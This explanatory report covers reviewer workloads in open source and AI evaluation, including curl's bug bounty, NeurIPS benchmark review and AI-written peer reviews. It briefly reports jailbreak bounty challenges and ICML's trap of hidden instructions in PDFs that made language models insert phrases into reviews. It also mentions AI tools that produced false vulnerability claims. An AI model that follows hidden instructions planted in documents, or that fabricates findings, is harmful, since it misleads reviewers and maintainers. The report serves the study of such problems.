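
### Godot's reviewers and the CNCF survey

Early in 2026, Rémi Verschelde, project manager of the open source game engine Godot, called AI-written pull requests "increasingly draining and demoralizing", according to PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*. Kotaku linked these submissions to a backlog of more than 4,600 open pull requests.

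Godot (2026), the project's own account, puts less of the blame on AI. It attributes much of the backlog to a shortage of qualified reviewers and some of it to healthy interest and caution about new features. The shortage existed before AI-generated code, but the project had "successfully ignored" it. AI then increased submissions while the number of reviewers stayed the same. The project calls reviewing its largest bottleneck and has decided to restrict what newcomers may submit.

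Godot's reviewers used to accept tedious work because they were teaching someone who might later join them. They lose that reason if a contributor only passes review comments to a language model. Afroz and colleagues quote mentors who describe the same change. Mistakes in a beginner's code used to show what they had misunderstood, but AI hides those gaps, and one mentor felt they were doing "free work for robots to validate their code".

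Submissions from people who will never learn the project can make mentoring a poor use of a maintainer's time. Suppose a maintainer needs four hours to guide a newcomer through a change that the maintainer could make alone in two, so mentoring takes two extra hours. If one newcomer in 20 becomes a reviewer who contributes 60 hours, the project gains an average of three hours per newcomer, and mentoring is worthwhile. If half of the submissions now come from people who will never learn the project, and the maintainer can't tell which half, the average gain falls to 1.5 hours. The maintainer would do better to stop mentoring, even though genuine newcomers are as promising as before. A maintainer could lose their sense of purpose this way without being exhausted.

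Other maintainers are more positive about AI. In 2026, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, published interim survey results from 133 respondents working on nearly 100 projects. Nearly half used AI assistants in their code editors or on the command line. They reported the greatest benefits in writing and restructuring code, improving documentation, debugging, understanding unfamiliar code and analysing pull requests.

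Most respondents reviewed AI-generated contributions as they would any other, and over a quarter preferred to ask the contributor for improvements. Fewer than 4% said their project prohibited AI. Respondents still worried about security flaws, licensing and the burden on reviewers. They volunteered for a survey about AI, and most of them write code, so they may be keener on AI than the average reviewer. Their answers are compatible with Godot's experience, because AI can save a maintainer time debugging and also bring in bad pull requests.

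### Contractors and career changers in AI safety

These surveys cover open source maintainers in general, and maintainers of AI safety tools may stop for different reasons. A short contract, like the three-month one for Inspect Evals in autumn 2025, can end while its maintainers still want to continue. Better-paid work is also a plausible reason to leave, since contractors may have other clients and AI companies hire people with the same skills. Arcadia Impact's staffing figures can't show whether anyone left for this reason, because they are in full-time equivalents.

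Volunteers often come to these projects to learn or to change careers. The former iOS engineer who added MORU Bench to Inspect Evals was testing whether benchmarking suited him. Someone who contributes for these reasons may stop after learning what they wanted to know or getting a job, without burnout or grievance. The five-week cohorts make this turnover regular, so the project has to keep training new reviewers to maintain its capacity.

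Sanko and colleagues' activity-based method can't yet help identify maintainers at risk here, because it requires three years of someone's history in a project and Inspect Evals has been public for only two.

Tidelift's findings on solo maintainers may apply better to evals submitted since May 2026, because authors now keep the code in their own repositories. An academic who wrote an eval for a paper has little reason to maintain it after moving to another project. If that author stops answering bug reports, there may be no one else with permission to merge a fix, and users will have to copy the code and repair it themselves.

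## What paying for reports buys

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to anyone who finds a certain kind of flaw, usually a security flaw. It could help a project that is short of volunteers, because it attracts outsiders and pays them only when they find something. But the project still has to read everything that people send in.

### Who bears which cost

An organisation first publishes a scope listing the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. The scope for curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, excluded its experimental WebSocket code. Researchers, often called bug hunters, then search at their own expense and submit private reports, typically through a platform such as HackerOne.

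The next step is triage, in which someone tries to reproduce the flaw, checks whether it is already known, and decides whether it is a security problem and how serious it is. The first person to submit a valid report gets the reward, and duplicates usually earn nothing. Finally, the project fixes the flaw and publishes an advisory, often with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

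Hunters therefore are not paid for unsuccessful searches, the sponsor pays for successful ones, and maintainers triage the reports and fix the flaws. In a company, the sponsor also employs the maintainers, but in open source the sponsor may be an outside organisation. For years, a fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid curl's rewards and HackerOne hosted the program for free, while curl's own team assessed the reports and fixed the flaws.

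### Thirty-five programs on HackerOne

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programs had paid by early 2016. The number of discoveries in a program grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many discoveries. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for an older theory that each tester has different skills and so finds flaws that others miss.

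The data cover only rewarded reports, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the diminishing returns that the formula for independent reviewers predicts. People who searched and found nothing are probably missing. Everyone included found at least one flaw, which by itself would make discoveries grow roughly in line with the number of researchers. Large, complicated products may also attract more researchers and contain more flaws. A project therefore can't use the exponent to estimate how much one more researcher would find.

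The results on timing are more useful. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a program's launch and then fell roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, the weekly number after a year is about a fifth of the first week's. This is an average, and some programs, such as Twitter's, differed by having an almost constant rate.

Individual researchers also had good reason to move on from a program. Within a single program, the probability of finding a kth vulnerability fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward for k vulnerabilities rose as k^1.40, so the expected payoff (their product) fell as k^−0.45. By the tenth vulnerability, the probability is about 1.4% of its initial value and the total reward is 25 times as large, which leaves the expected payoff at about 35% of its initial value. For someone who worked across all the programs, the expected payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19.

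New programs drew researchers away from existing ones. In a month when one more program launched, each existing program received about one or two fewer reports. Older programs lost less than younger ones. In the analysis that compares each program with its own past, the loss disappeared after about 16 months, perhaps because the researchers most inclined to move had already left.

These results are discouraging for an old, unglamorous artifact, such as a two-year-old eval with a few hundred users. It might get a burst of reports when the bounty opens and few afterwards. Programs for popular websites also received more reports, an advantage the eval lacks. Raising the reward may help, but it makes later findings expensive. Programs' total payments grew as the number of findings to the power 1.27, so twice as many findings cost about 2.4 times as much.

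Maillart and colleagues recommend that programs recruit new researchers, draw attention to major software updates, and perhaps raise rewards temporarily when those updates come out. For an eval, the release of a much more capable model would also be a good time to do this, since the model may exploit loopholes that earlier models never used.

### What outsiders find in browsers

A bounty can add to what a strong internal team finds, as Chromium and Firefox show. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox. Outsiders submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

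Outsiders and staff found different kinds of flaws. In Chromium, internal reports most often involved reading or writing outside a block of memory, while external reports most often involved using memory that the program had already freed. Outsiders also focused more on the stable releases that ordinary people use. Hiring more people like the existing staff might not provide this benefit, which resembles the gain from adding a biologist to a team of engineers.

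More than 90% of the vulnerabilities in stable releases had only one reporter. When two reviewers' lists overlap this little, many defects usually remain. But the developers fixed about a fifth of all vulnerabilities within five days of the first report, which left others little time to find them again. Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of flaws are quick to find and that the rest may stay hidden for a long time.

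Bug hunters didn't always focus on the components that attackers exploited. Outsiders rarely reported flaws in Firefox's XPConnect, the component attackers exploited most often. The comparison rests on only 18 exploited vulnerabilities in Firefox and 37 in Chromium. Still, an eval project could have a similar problem if it paid hunters the same for a typo in a question as for a loophole that changes a model's score.

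The researchers analysed valid reports, so their results provide little evidence of how much work the invalid ones caused. Google and Mozilla can also pay people to do that work, but most open source projects can't.

### The maintainers' side

Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty...*, studied the maintainers who receive the reports. Most of them had used huntr, a platform that pays people who find flaws in open source projects and leaves the review to the maintainers. In a first survey, 51 maintainers listed benefits and difficulties. In a second, 90 maintainers rated those items. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from the first group.

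The maintainers rated hunters' focus on money or CVEs as the hardest problem, followed by pressure to review quickly. Low-quality reports and spam, which they had mentioned most often in the first survey (22 of 51), ranked fifth, and the time that review takes ranked ninth.

The researchers turned the ratings into scores for comparing pairs of problems. The probability that a maintainer considers one problem worse than another is the first problem's score divided by the sum of both scores. Hunters' motives scored 0.141 and the time required scored 0.066, so there is a 68% probability (0.141 / 0.207) that a maintainer considers the motives worse, and a 32% probability that they consider the time required worse.

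Eleven of the 17 maintainers interviewed had received reports that overstated a flaw's severity, which can raise the reward. Seven described attacks that would work only if the attacker already had administrator privileges. One said reporters would "check off all the maximums". The maintainer then has to argue about severity with someone who has money at stake.

One maintainer felt pressure to reply quickly, worried that a delay might tempt the reporter to publish or exploit the flaw. Another had a vulnerability become public the day before the Christmas holidays. Deadlines like these can disrupt a project's other work even if the total hours are modest.

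Many of the maintainers also lacked the expertise they needed. Of the 90 in the second survey, 62 had no security background. One interviewee struggled so much to repair a flaw that they removed part of the product's functionality instead. The feature maintainers most wanted from a bounty platform was a way to ask security experts or other maintainers for help. Paying hunters doesn't provide this, but a good report can teach a maintainer something. In the first survey, 18 of the 51 maintainers listed learning as a benefit.

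In the first survey, 33 maintainers also mentioned better security, and the highest-rated benefit in the second was that hunters reported flaws privately. But the researchers recruited largely from projects that had confirmed at least one vulnerability through huntr, so projects that received only junk reports are probably missing from the surveys. They also finished collecting data in May 2024, before the worst of the AI-generated reports reached curl.

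### The cost of a valid finding

Let t be the average number of hours it takes to triage a report, and q the share of reports that are valid. On average, a project has to read 1/q reports to get one valid finding, so each valid finding costs

t / q hours of triage.

If triage takes three hours per report and 15% of reports are valid, reviewers spend 20 hours for each valid report. If only 5% are valid, they spend 60 hours. Suppose a project pays reviewers $50 an hour and hunters $1,150 for each valid report. Triage then costs $1,000 per valid report in the first case, slightly less than the reward, and $3,000 in the second, more than two and a half times the reward.

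t and q can change together. A crude fake takes a minute to reject, but a plausible one can take an afternoon. If bad reports become both more common and more convincing, the cost per finding rises faster than it would from the fall in q alone.

For the hunter, a report with a 5% chance of earning $1,150 is worth $57.50 on average. That may not justify two days of careful work, but it easily justifies ten minutes with a language model. When reports take less time to write, hunters can profit from submitting ones they think are unlikely to be valid, while someone else spends three hours checking each one.

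### curl's bounty, 2019 to 2026

curl launched its bounty in April 2019. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described the results on his blog for years, so curl has unusually good public records of what its reports were worth.

The bounty worked well for several years. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg counted 415 reports up to around the end of 2023. Of these, 64 (15%) were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The other two thirds were neither, but Stenberg could usually dismiss them quickly.

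He also described an early example from 28 December 2023, when a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a memory flaw in curl's WebSocket code. The report was neat, in good English, and included a proposed fix, so it took longer to dismiss than a worse one would have. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw. He then asked the user a series of questions, received answers that made no sense, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies.

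Even honest reports can be hard to judge. In 2022, someone reported that a malicious server could make curl run in a pointless loop. Stenberg decided that this was a bug but not a vulnerability, because it seriously affected only programs that already allowed a transfer to go on forever. The reporter disagreed, and having more bug hunters would not have settled the question.

In 2025, the share of confirmed reports fell from above 15% to below 5%. In one week that December, curl received 12 submissions on HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 20 December, though some good reports arrived by email. The next week, it received nine reports and confirmed one vulnerability. In his newsletter of 27 December, Stenberg mentioned a 736-line report and complained that AI nearly always made reports longer than necessary.

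Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that curl's bounty rewards would stop on 31 January. The program had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, or about $1,150 each. Stenberg gave three reasons for ending it: AI-generated junk, worse reports from people, and reporters who seemed keener to argue for their findings than to help fix them. According to the project's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, bounties create "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for using AI to find real flaws, thought ending the bounty was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

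Bounties can't fully explain the rise in reports to curl. HackerOne found that report numbers at other open source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same year. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem but didn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

curl changed its reporting channel at the same time, from HackerOne to GitHub. This turned out to be a mistake. GitHub had no way to publish invalid reports and mark them as such, no labels for counting AI junk, and no private comments for the security team. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

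### Good reports in large numbers

The number of reports fell sharply after the bounty ended, but only briefly. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports had been arriving at about twice the 2025 rate since the return to HackerOne. Nearly every report involved AI, but AI junk was no longer a problem. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, and more of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. One fairly typical week brought seven reports and one confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 11 April.

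Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were guessing for money. It probably didn't cause the improvement in the good reports, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are a more likely cause. The rewards, the channel and the tools all changed within a few months, so curl's experience can't show how much each contributed.

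By the triage formula, curl had become much more efficient. At three hours per report, each valid finding again took about 20 hours of triage, down from 60. But the formula doesn't measure the team's total workload, which was growing. If reports rose from 3.5 to 7 a week and the valid share from 5% to 15%, triage would double from 10.5 to 21 hours a week, and the number of vulnerabilities to repair would rise sixfold, from about one every six weeks to one a week. If repairing each vulnerability and writing its advisory took another ten hours, the total would rise from about 12 hours a week to about 32.

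In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day, and that he spent almost all his time checking claims, writing patches and advisories, and working out when each flaw had first appeared. He normally worked about 50 hours a week, but now his wife was worried about his hours for the first time. In his 5 June newsletter, he apologized to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their proposed changes.

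The team then closed its vulnerability submission form for July. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* announced that customers with paid support contracts would still get help during the month. He had half expected worried companies to buy contracts, but none did. His *What the bliss taught us* reports that the maintainers felt better within days and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. He knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure.

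Reports kept coming in large numbers in the autumn. On 14 October, curl released a version that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them high-severity. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This gives up the private reporting that the maintainers in Ayala's survey valued most, and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. Stenberg accepted these drawbacks because the team could no longer keep up, and he limited the change to less serious flaws, which made up over 90% of submissions. He hopes more people will share the work, though he doesn't expect each report to take less of it. Within weeks, an AI scanning service that curl had joined added 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the team confirmed five.

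By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. That is almost as many as its bounty produced in nearly seven years, and most of the 81 came after the rewards ended. Money was not necessary to attract reports, at least for a famous project in the age of AI tools.

Some bug hunters want recognition instead of money. One reporter wanted a CVE for a flaw that curl had fixed in December 2025 but considered too unlikely to cause harm to warrant one. The reporter appealed in February 2026 to MITRE, which handles such disputes, and Stenberg had to explain curl's decision three times before MITRE agreed with it in June. The dispute continued even though curl had stopped paying for reports. An obscure eval offers much less prestige than curl, so it might still need to pay to attract anyone.

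### Bounties in AI safety

AI companies have mostly paid for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype safeguard, for rewards of up to $15,000. The full reward required a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

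Anthropic then opened a week-long public challenge with an updated system. According to the company, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, four passed all eight levels, and the winners received $55,000. The average payment was about $15 per hour, which is low for skilled work, because most participants earned nothing. Later in 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks.

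Such challenges are easier to triage than curl's bounty because the organisers choose the questions in advance and can rerun a successful prompt. They also test a company's own safeguards rather than an open artifact. A similar bounty for an eval would work best for defects that a hunter can demonstrate, such as a scorer that rejects a correct solution or awards points to an agent that does nothing.

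The huntr platform comes closer to covering open AI safety projects, because since 30 November 2023 it has accepted only open source AI and machine learning software. But it pays for reports of security vulnerabilities, and a wrong answer in a biosecurity eval's answer key doesn't count as one, even if it distorts the results.

Other payments are for new tasks. In late 2023, METR offered $200 for a usable specification of a task for AI agents and $2,000 to $4,000 for a fully implemented and tested task. Most of the money was therefore for building and testing, which leaves the buyer less to do. Paying for tasks without requiring that work can lengthen the review queue. Humanity's Last Exam paid both for questions and for reports of errors in them.

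Paying for error reports doesn't add reviewers who can judge them. Suppose a project has 45 hours of review time a week and 40 hours of existing work. If a bounty attracts one report a week and each report takes three hours to triage, two hours remain. Two reports a week would take six hours, and the backlog would grow. If 15% of reports are valid, each valid finding takes 20 hours of triage on average, so the project can handle at most one every four weeks, regardless of its bounty budget.

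A bounty relieves a shortage of people who search for defects, but it can worsen a shortage of experts who can decide whether something is a defect, because it gives them more reports to judge. If a library has one biologist, every disputed biology answer goes to that person, who may previously have been reviewing new evals.

### Deposits, reputation and paid triage

A project can try to discourage bad reports by asking hunters for a small refundable deposit, which it keeps if the report is invalid. With a $1,150 reward, a $60 deposit makes a report unprofitable if its chance of being valid is below about 5%, even if it takes no time to write.

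This deters people who know they are guessing, but it does much less to deter someone who believes a language model's false claim and thinks the report is almost certain to earn a reward. Stenberg considered charging a fee but rejected it for now, because international payments and disputed charges would create more work and some people with real findings would stay away. A refundable deposit would have the same drawbacks, and hunters might also distrust a project that profits from rejecting their reports.

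Reputation rules limit submissions from people with a poor record. In Ayala and colleagues' second survey, better reputation features were among the additions maintainers most wanted. curl's experience suggests that such rules are easy to overestimate. The user behind the false WebSocket report had a decent reputation, and most of curl's reports come from people who have never submitted anything to the project. Strict rules would exclude many of these newcomers and the fresh skills that Maillart and colleagues consider the main benefit of a bounty. A milder option would be to limit how many reports a newcomer can have open at once, which caps the damage without requiring a track record.

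Requiring evidence probably does more good. A hunter who supplies a short explanation and a program that reproduces the flaw saves the maintainers much of the checking. For an eval, the equivalent is a transcript and a script that reruns the scorer on it. AI has made such evidence easy to produce, so it no longer proves that the hunter put in much effort, but it still shows whether the flaw is real.

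Paid triage adds reviewing hours directly, and how much it helps depends on what is wrong with the reports. Suppose a project receives 100 reports that would each take a maintainer three hours to review, and it hires someone who rejects 80% of the worthless ones. If five reports are valid and 95 are worthless, the maintainers have 24 left to read, and their work falls from 300 hours to 72.

curl's reports in 2026 were different. About 15% were vulnerabilities and, on average, another 43% were ordinary bugs. With that mix, the same person can reject only about 34 of the 100 reports, and the maintainers still have to spend about 198 hours on the rest. At that point, the project needs people who understand its code well enough to judge and repair real defects. Stenberg's own request was for companies that use curl to pay for more developers.

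## What conference peer review checks

Machine learning conferences already have thousands of researchers who review other people's work without pay, and it is hard to recruit that many with a bounty. Many benchmarks get their authority with users from being accepted at one of these conferences. NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, and renamed it Evaluations and Datasets for 2026. The track's rules are a good guide to the checks an accepted benchmark has had to pass.

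### Required files and checks

In its 2026 call for papers, NeurIPS required new datasets to be hosted where reviewers could open them without asking permission, and to be described in Croissant, a machine-readable format with fields for known biases, limitations and intended uses. Datasets over 4 GB also needed a small sample. Code was required if the main contribution was something reviewers would have to inspect in working form, such as a benchmark suite or an evaluation environment. NeurIPS could reject a paper without review if its files were missing or inaccessible.

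The track's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026, last updated in April) set a single deadline of 6 May for the paper, data and code. It allows authors to keep some test questions private to prevent contamination, but the public part has to be the main contribution. Reviewers therefore judge a private set only by its description.

Reviewers had four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, to write their reviews. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS asks them to assess a benchmark's task design, its choice of items, and whether another team could rerun it from the paper. For a new dataset, they must also check whether the Croissant file is valid and complete, whether they can access the data, and whether the paper is properly anonymized. A program tests the links and metadata beforehand and gives reviewers a report.

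None of these checks covers whether the answer to a task is right. The guidelines set no minimum number of tasks for reviewers to read and don't require transcripts of models attempting them. For software tools, reviewers have to verify that the code is "accessible, executable, properly anonymized, and sufficiently documented". They would probably have to run the code to verify that it is executable, but a toolkit can start up without errors and still mark correct answers wrong.

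For papers in the benchmark design category, the guidelines only "strongly encourage" code, and authors can submit a written justification instead. This is hard to reconcile with the call for papers, which requires code for benchmark suites. The guidelines also warn that nobody has vetted the submitted code and advise running it only in an isolated environment. This precaution is sensible, but it adds work for busy volunteer reviewers.

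After the 2025 round, NeurIPS surveyed the track's 2,680 reviewers, and 155 (6%) replied. Of those, 11% said they had judged datasets from the paper alone, and about 10% had trouble getting access to the data, mostly because of broken links or very large files. Conscientious reviewers were probably more likely to reply, which would make 11% an underestimate. Some of the other 89% presumably looked at only a few rows.

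Even a conscientious panel would miss most faulty tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which 25 are faulty. Four reviewers each read 20 randomly chosen tasks, with no overlap, and recognise a fault one time in five. On average they will read four faulty tasks and recognise 0.8 of them, with a 44% chance of recognising none. If they find one and the authors fix it, the benchmark will still have 24 faulty tasks.

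### Submissions and reviewers

The figures that conference organisers have published don't show reviewers having far more papers each than they used to, even though the conferences have grown very fast.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 1,474 | 1.1 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | over 8,000 | about 1.1 |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.1 |
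| NeurIPS 2025, datasets and benchmarks | 1,995 | 2,680 | 0.7 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 1.1 |
| ICML 2026 | over 24,000 | 17,000 | about 1.4 |

NeurIPS received 13 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2014, but the number of papers per reviewer was almost the same. Each paper gets several reviews, so a reviewer handles more papers than the number in the last column. In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers wrote about four reviews each (roughly 6,000 scores from 1,474 people). At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each, according to ICLR's retrospective.

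Conferences manage this by recruiting authors as reviewers, so the supply of reviewers grows with demand, much as it did in the Inspect Evals cohorts. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the previous year's number, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000. However, ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among the conference's reviewers.

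The shortage is of reviewers with relevant expertise. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that recruiting on this scale makes inexperienced people more likely to handle a paper, and that the existing pool may not be qualified in new topics such as language models. The problem is harder for the datasets track, because each paper needs someone who understands data and someone who knows the subject. Its organisers reported gaps in the subjects their reviewers covered, even though the track had more reviewers than papers.

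### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014, the programme chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%). Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

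The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), compared with 35.1% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. A paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

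Selections for talks and spotlights were even less reliable. One committee recommended 29 papers and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. A benchmark's "spotlight" label therefore shows that one committee rated it highly, but is weak evidence of anything more.

Much of the disagreement between reviewers was a matter of opinion. After Cortes and Lawrence adjusted the 2014 scores for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers didn't share. Benchmark papers may leave even more to opinion. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), the merit of a dataset can be highly subjective, and dataset papers are less often fundamentally "technically incorrect" than main-track papers. Audits of published benchmarks suggest that dataset papers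 seem incorrect less often because their errors are in individual tasks, which a reviewer who concentrates on the paper doesn't see.

The experiments provide little evidence of how many defects reviewers catch. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected four papers for what it considered a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them, in one case as a spotlight. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These six papers make up 3% of the 203 disagreements. A whole committee can therefore miss or excuse a serious flaw, but nobody knows how many flaws both committees missed, because the chairs had no independent list of errors to check the reviews against.

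Ethics flags come closer to a test of detection, since reviewers had to notice a problem and report it. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The two-list method for estimating undetected defects estimates that about 170 papers deserved a flag, of which the committees together flagged 42. That estimate is probably too high, because reviewers were unsure what deserved a flag and some flags were surely unnecessary. Still, such a small overlap is a bad sign for any check that depends on reviewers happening to notice a problem.

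More agreement between committees wouldn't necessarily improve review. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree and still choose badly. Likewise, two committees that read only the paper could agree about a benchmark and both miss that its answer key is faulty.

### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers now use a language model for part of their work. In late 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR submission. He asked for help on social media, and the detection company Pangram Labs responded, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Naddaf reported in *Nature* that Pangram classified about 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. That would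 be about 16,000 fully generated reviews, though AI detectors make mistakes and Pangram sells one.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Its organisers ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs, who supervise a paper's reviewers, which reviews both classified as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. Reviewers repeatedly flagged for low quality lose their place in future rounds.

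ICML 2026 tested whether reviewers followed its ban on using language models. The organisers assigned reviewers either to a policy that banned the models or to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, and applied the ban only to people who had accepted it. They then hid instructions in each submitted PDF, visible to a model but not to a human reader, to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

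*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that the trap caught 506 reviewers under the ban, who had written 795 reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those caught. A designated reviewer is an author who reviews in return for having their own work considered. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, including those not covered by the ban, so the rate among reviewers under the ban was higher. The trap missed anyone who reworded the model's text or removed the hidden instructions.

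An anonymous survey afterwards suggests that ICML failed to detect many reviewers who broke its rules on language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one use that it prohibited. About 9% of ICML's reviewers responded, and some who broke the rules may not have admitted it.

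ICML had also assigned the policy at random for some papers and reviewers. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. This is good evidence that a ban many people ignore changes little. It doesn't show that AI help is harmless or useless, because both groups included people who used it and none of these outcomes measures whether reviewers found the errors in a paper. Reviewers who paste a paper into the same model may also make the same mistakes, so three such reviews could be little more useful than one.

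The NeurIPS evaluations track bans reviewers from using language models or agents at all, partly to keep submissions confidential. Reviewers therefore can't use the AI-led method behind the largest audits of published benchmarks. They would have to check the tasks by hand, which the track's rules don't require.

### Venues for AI safety research

AI safety researchers have long relied on a quicker, less formal kind of review. They post papers and essays on sites such as the Alignment Forum, where anyone qualified and interested can criticise them publicly. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a plan for a journal in the field, describes this feedback as very uneven. A few papers attract deep scrutiny, but all except the most popular work often goes without expert review. Specialist workshops are an alternative, but their quality filters are weak, according to the same plan.

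The proposed journal would pay reviewers, publish their names, and have them write an abstract explaining the paper to readers. But *An alignment journal coming soon* describes the journal's subject as foundational alignment research, and writing an expert summary of a paper is not the same as testing a scorer. When the founders announced the journal, they were still looking for authors, reviewers and editors, so there was no record yet of how many papers it could handle.

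Some people in the field expect little from formal review. In the discussion of an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, one commenter with several physics publications recalled that the only useful feedback they had received from peer review was a reviewer pointing out a typo.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research outside the journal system, has considered a faster and lighter track for AI governance. Its *Team Discussion* (2026) also discusses whether to cover technical safety research without duplicating the alignment journal. One candidate for evaluation was the philosopher Toby Ord's post on how well reinforcement learning scales, in which he derives a chain of numerical conclusions from published charts. An evaluator can check such an argument by reading it and redoing the calculations. Reviewing an agent eval also involves running it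 and reading transcripts, which is closer to Inspect Evals' old procedure than to anything these venues offer.

### Acceptance and the quality of tasks

A user should treat an accepted benchmark's tasks as unaudited unless the paper describes a separate check of them. Acceptance is reasonable evidence that the benchmark has a clear purpose and that its files were available when reviewers looked. But it is very weak evidence that the answer key is right or that an agent can't cheat. The paper's own account of validation is stronger evidence, especially if experts solved the questions without seeing the key, as they did for GPQA Diamond.

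## How control catalogs and safety specs are reviewed

Reviewers can't test a sentence in a control catalog or safety spec directly, as they can test a scorer by giving it a correct answer and seeing whether it accepts it. An assessor can test how one organisation implemented a control, for example by sending forbidden commands to its filter. But if the commands get through, the control may be good and the filter badly built. Bad wording is usually discovered later, when two auditors disagree about the same system or an attack succeeds against an organisation that meets every control.

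Reviewers therefore have to find most defects by reading. They look for missing safeguards, duplicates, contradictions, vague wording, controls that nobody can assess, and controls that do no good.

### Defects in draft controls

Drafts from two organisations contain examples of most of these. NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalog of security controls, to AI. Each adaptation, called an overlay, selects existing controls and adds advice for one kind of AI system. OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of web security risks, publishes the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalog of testable requirements.

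Missing controls are hard to spot because reviewers have no text to object to. NIST looks for them by matching controls to each attack on a list of known attacks on AI, which shows where an attack has no control. This method can't reveal missing controls for attacks that aren't on the list. The January 2026 outline of the overlay for predictive AI also assumes that the organisation has already adopted SP 800-53's controls for moderate-impact systems. A start-up without those controls could follow the whole overlay and still lack basic protections. NIST specifically asked reviewers about this assumption.

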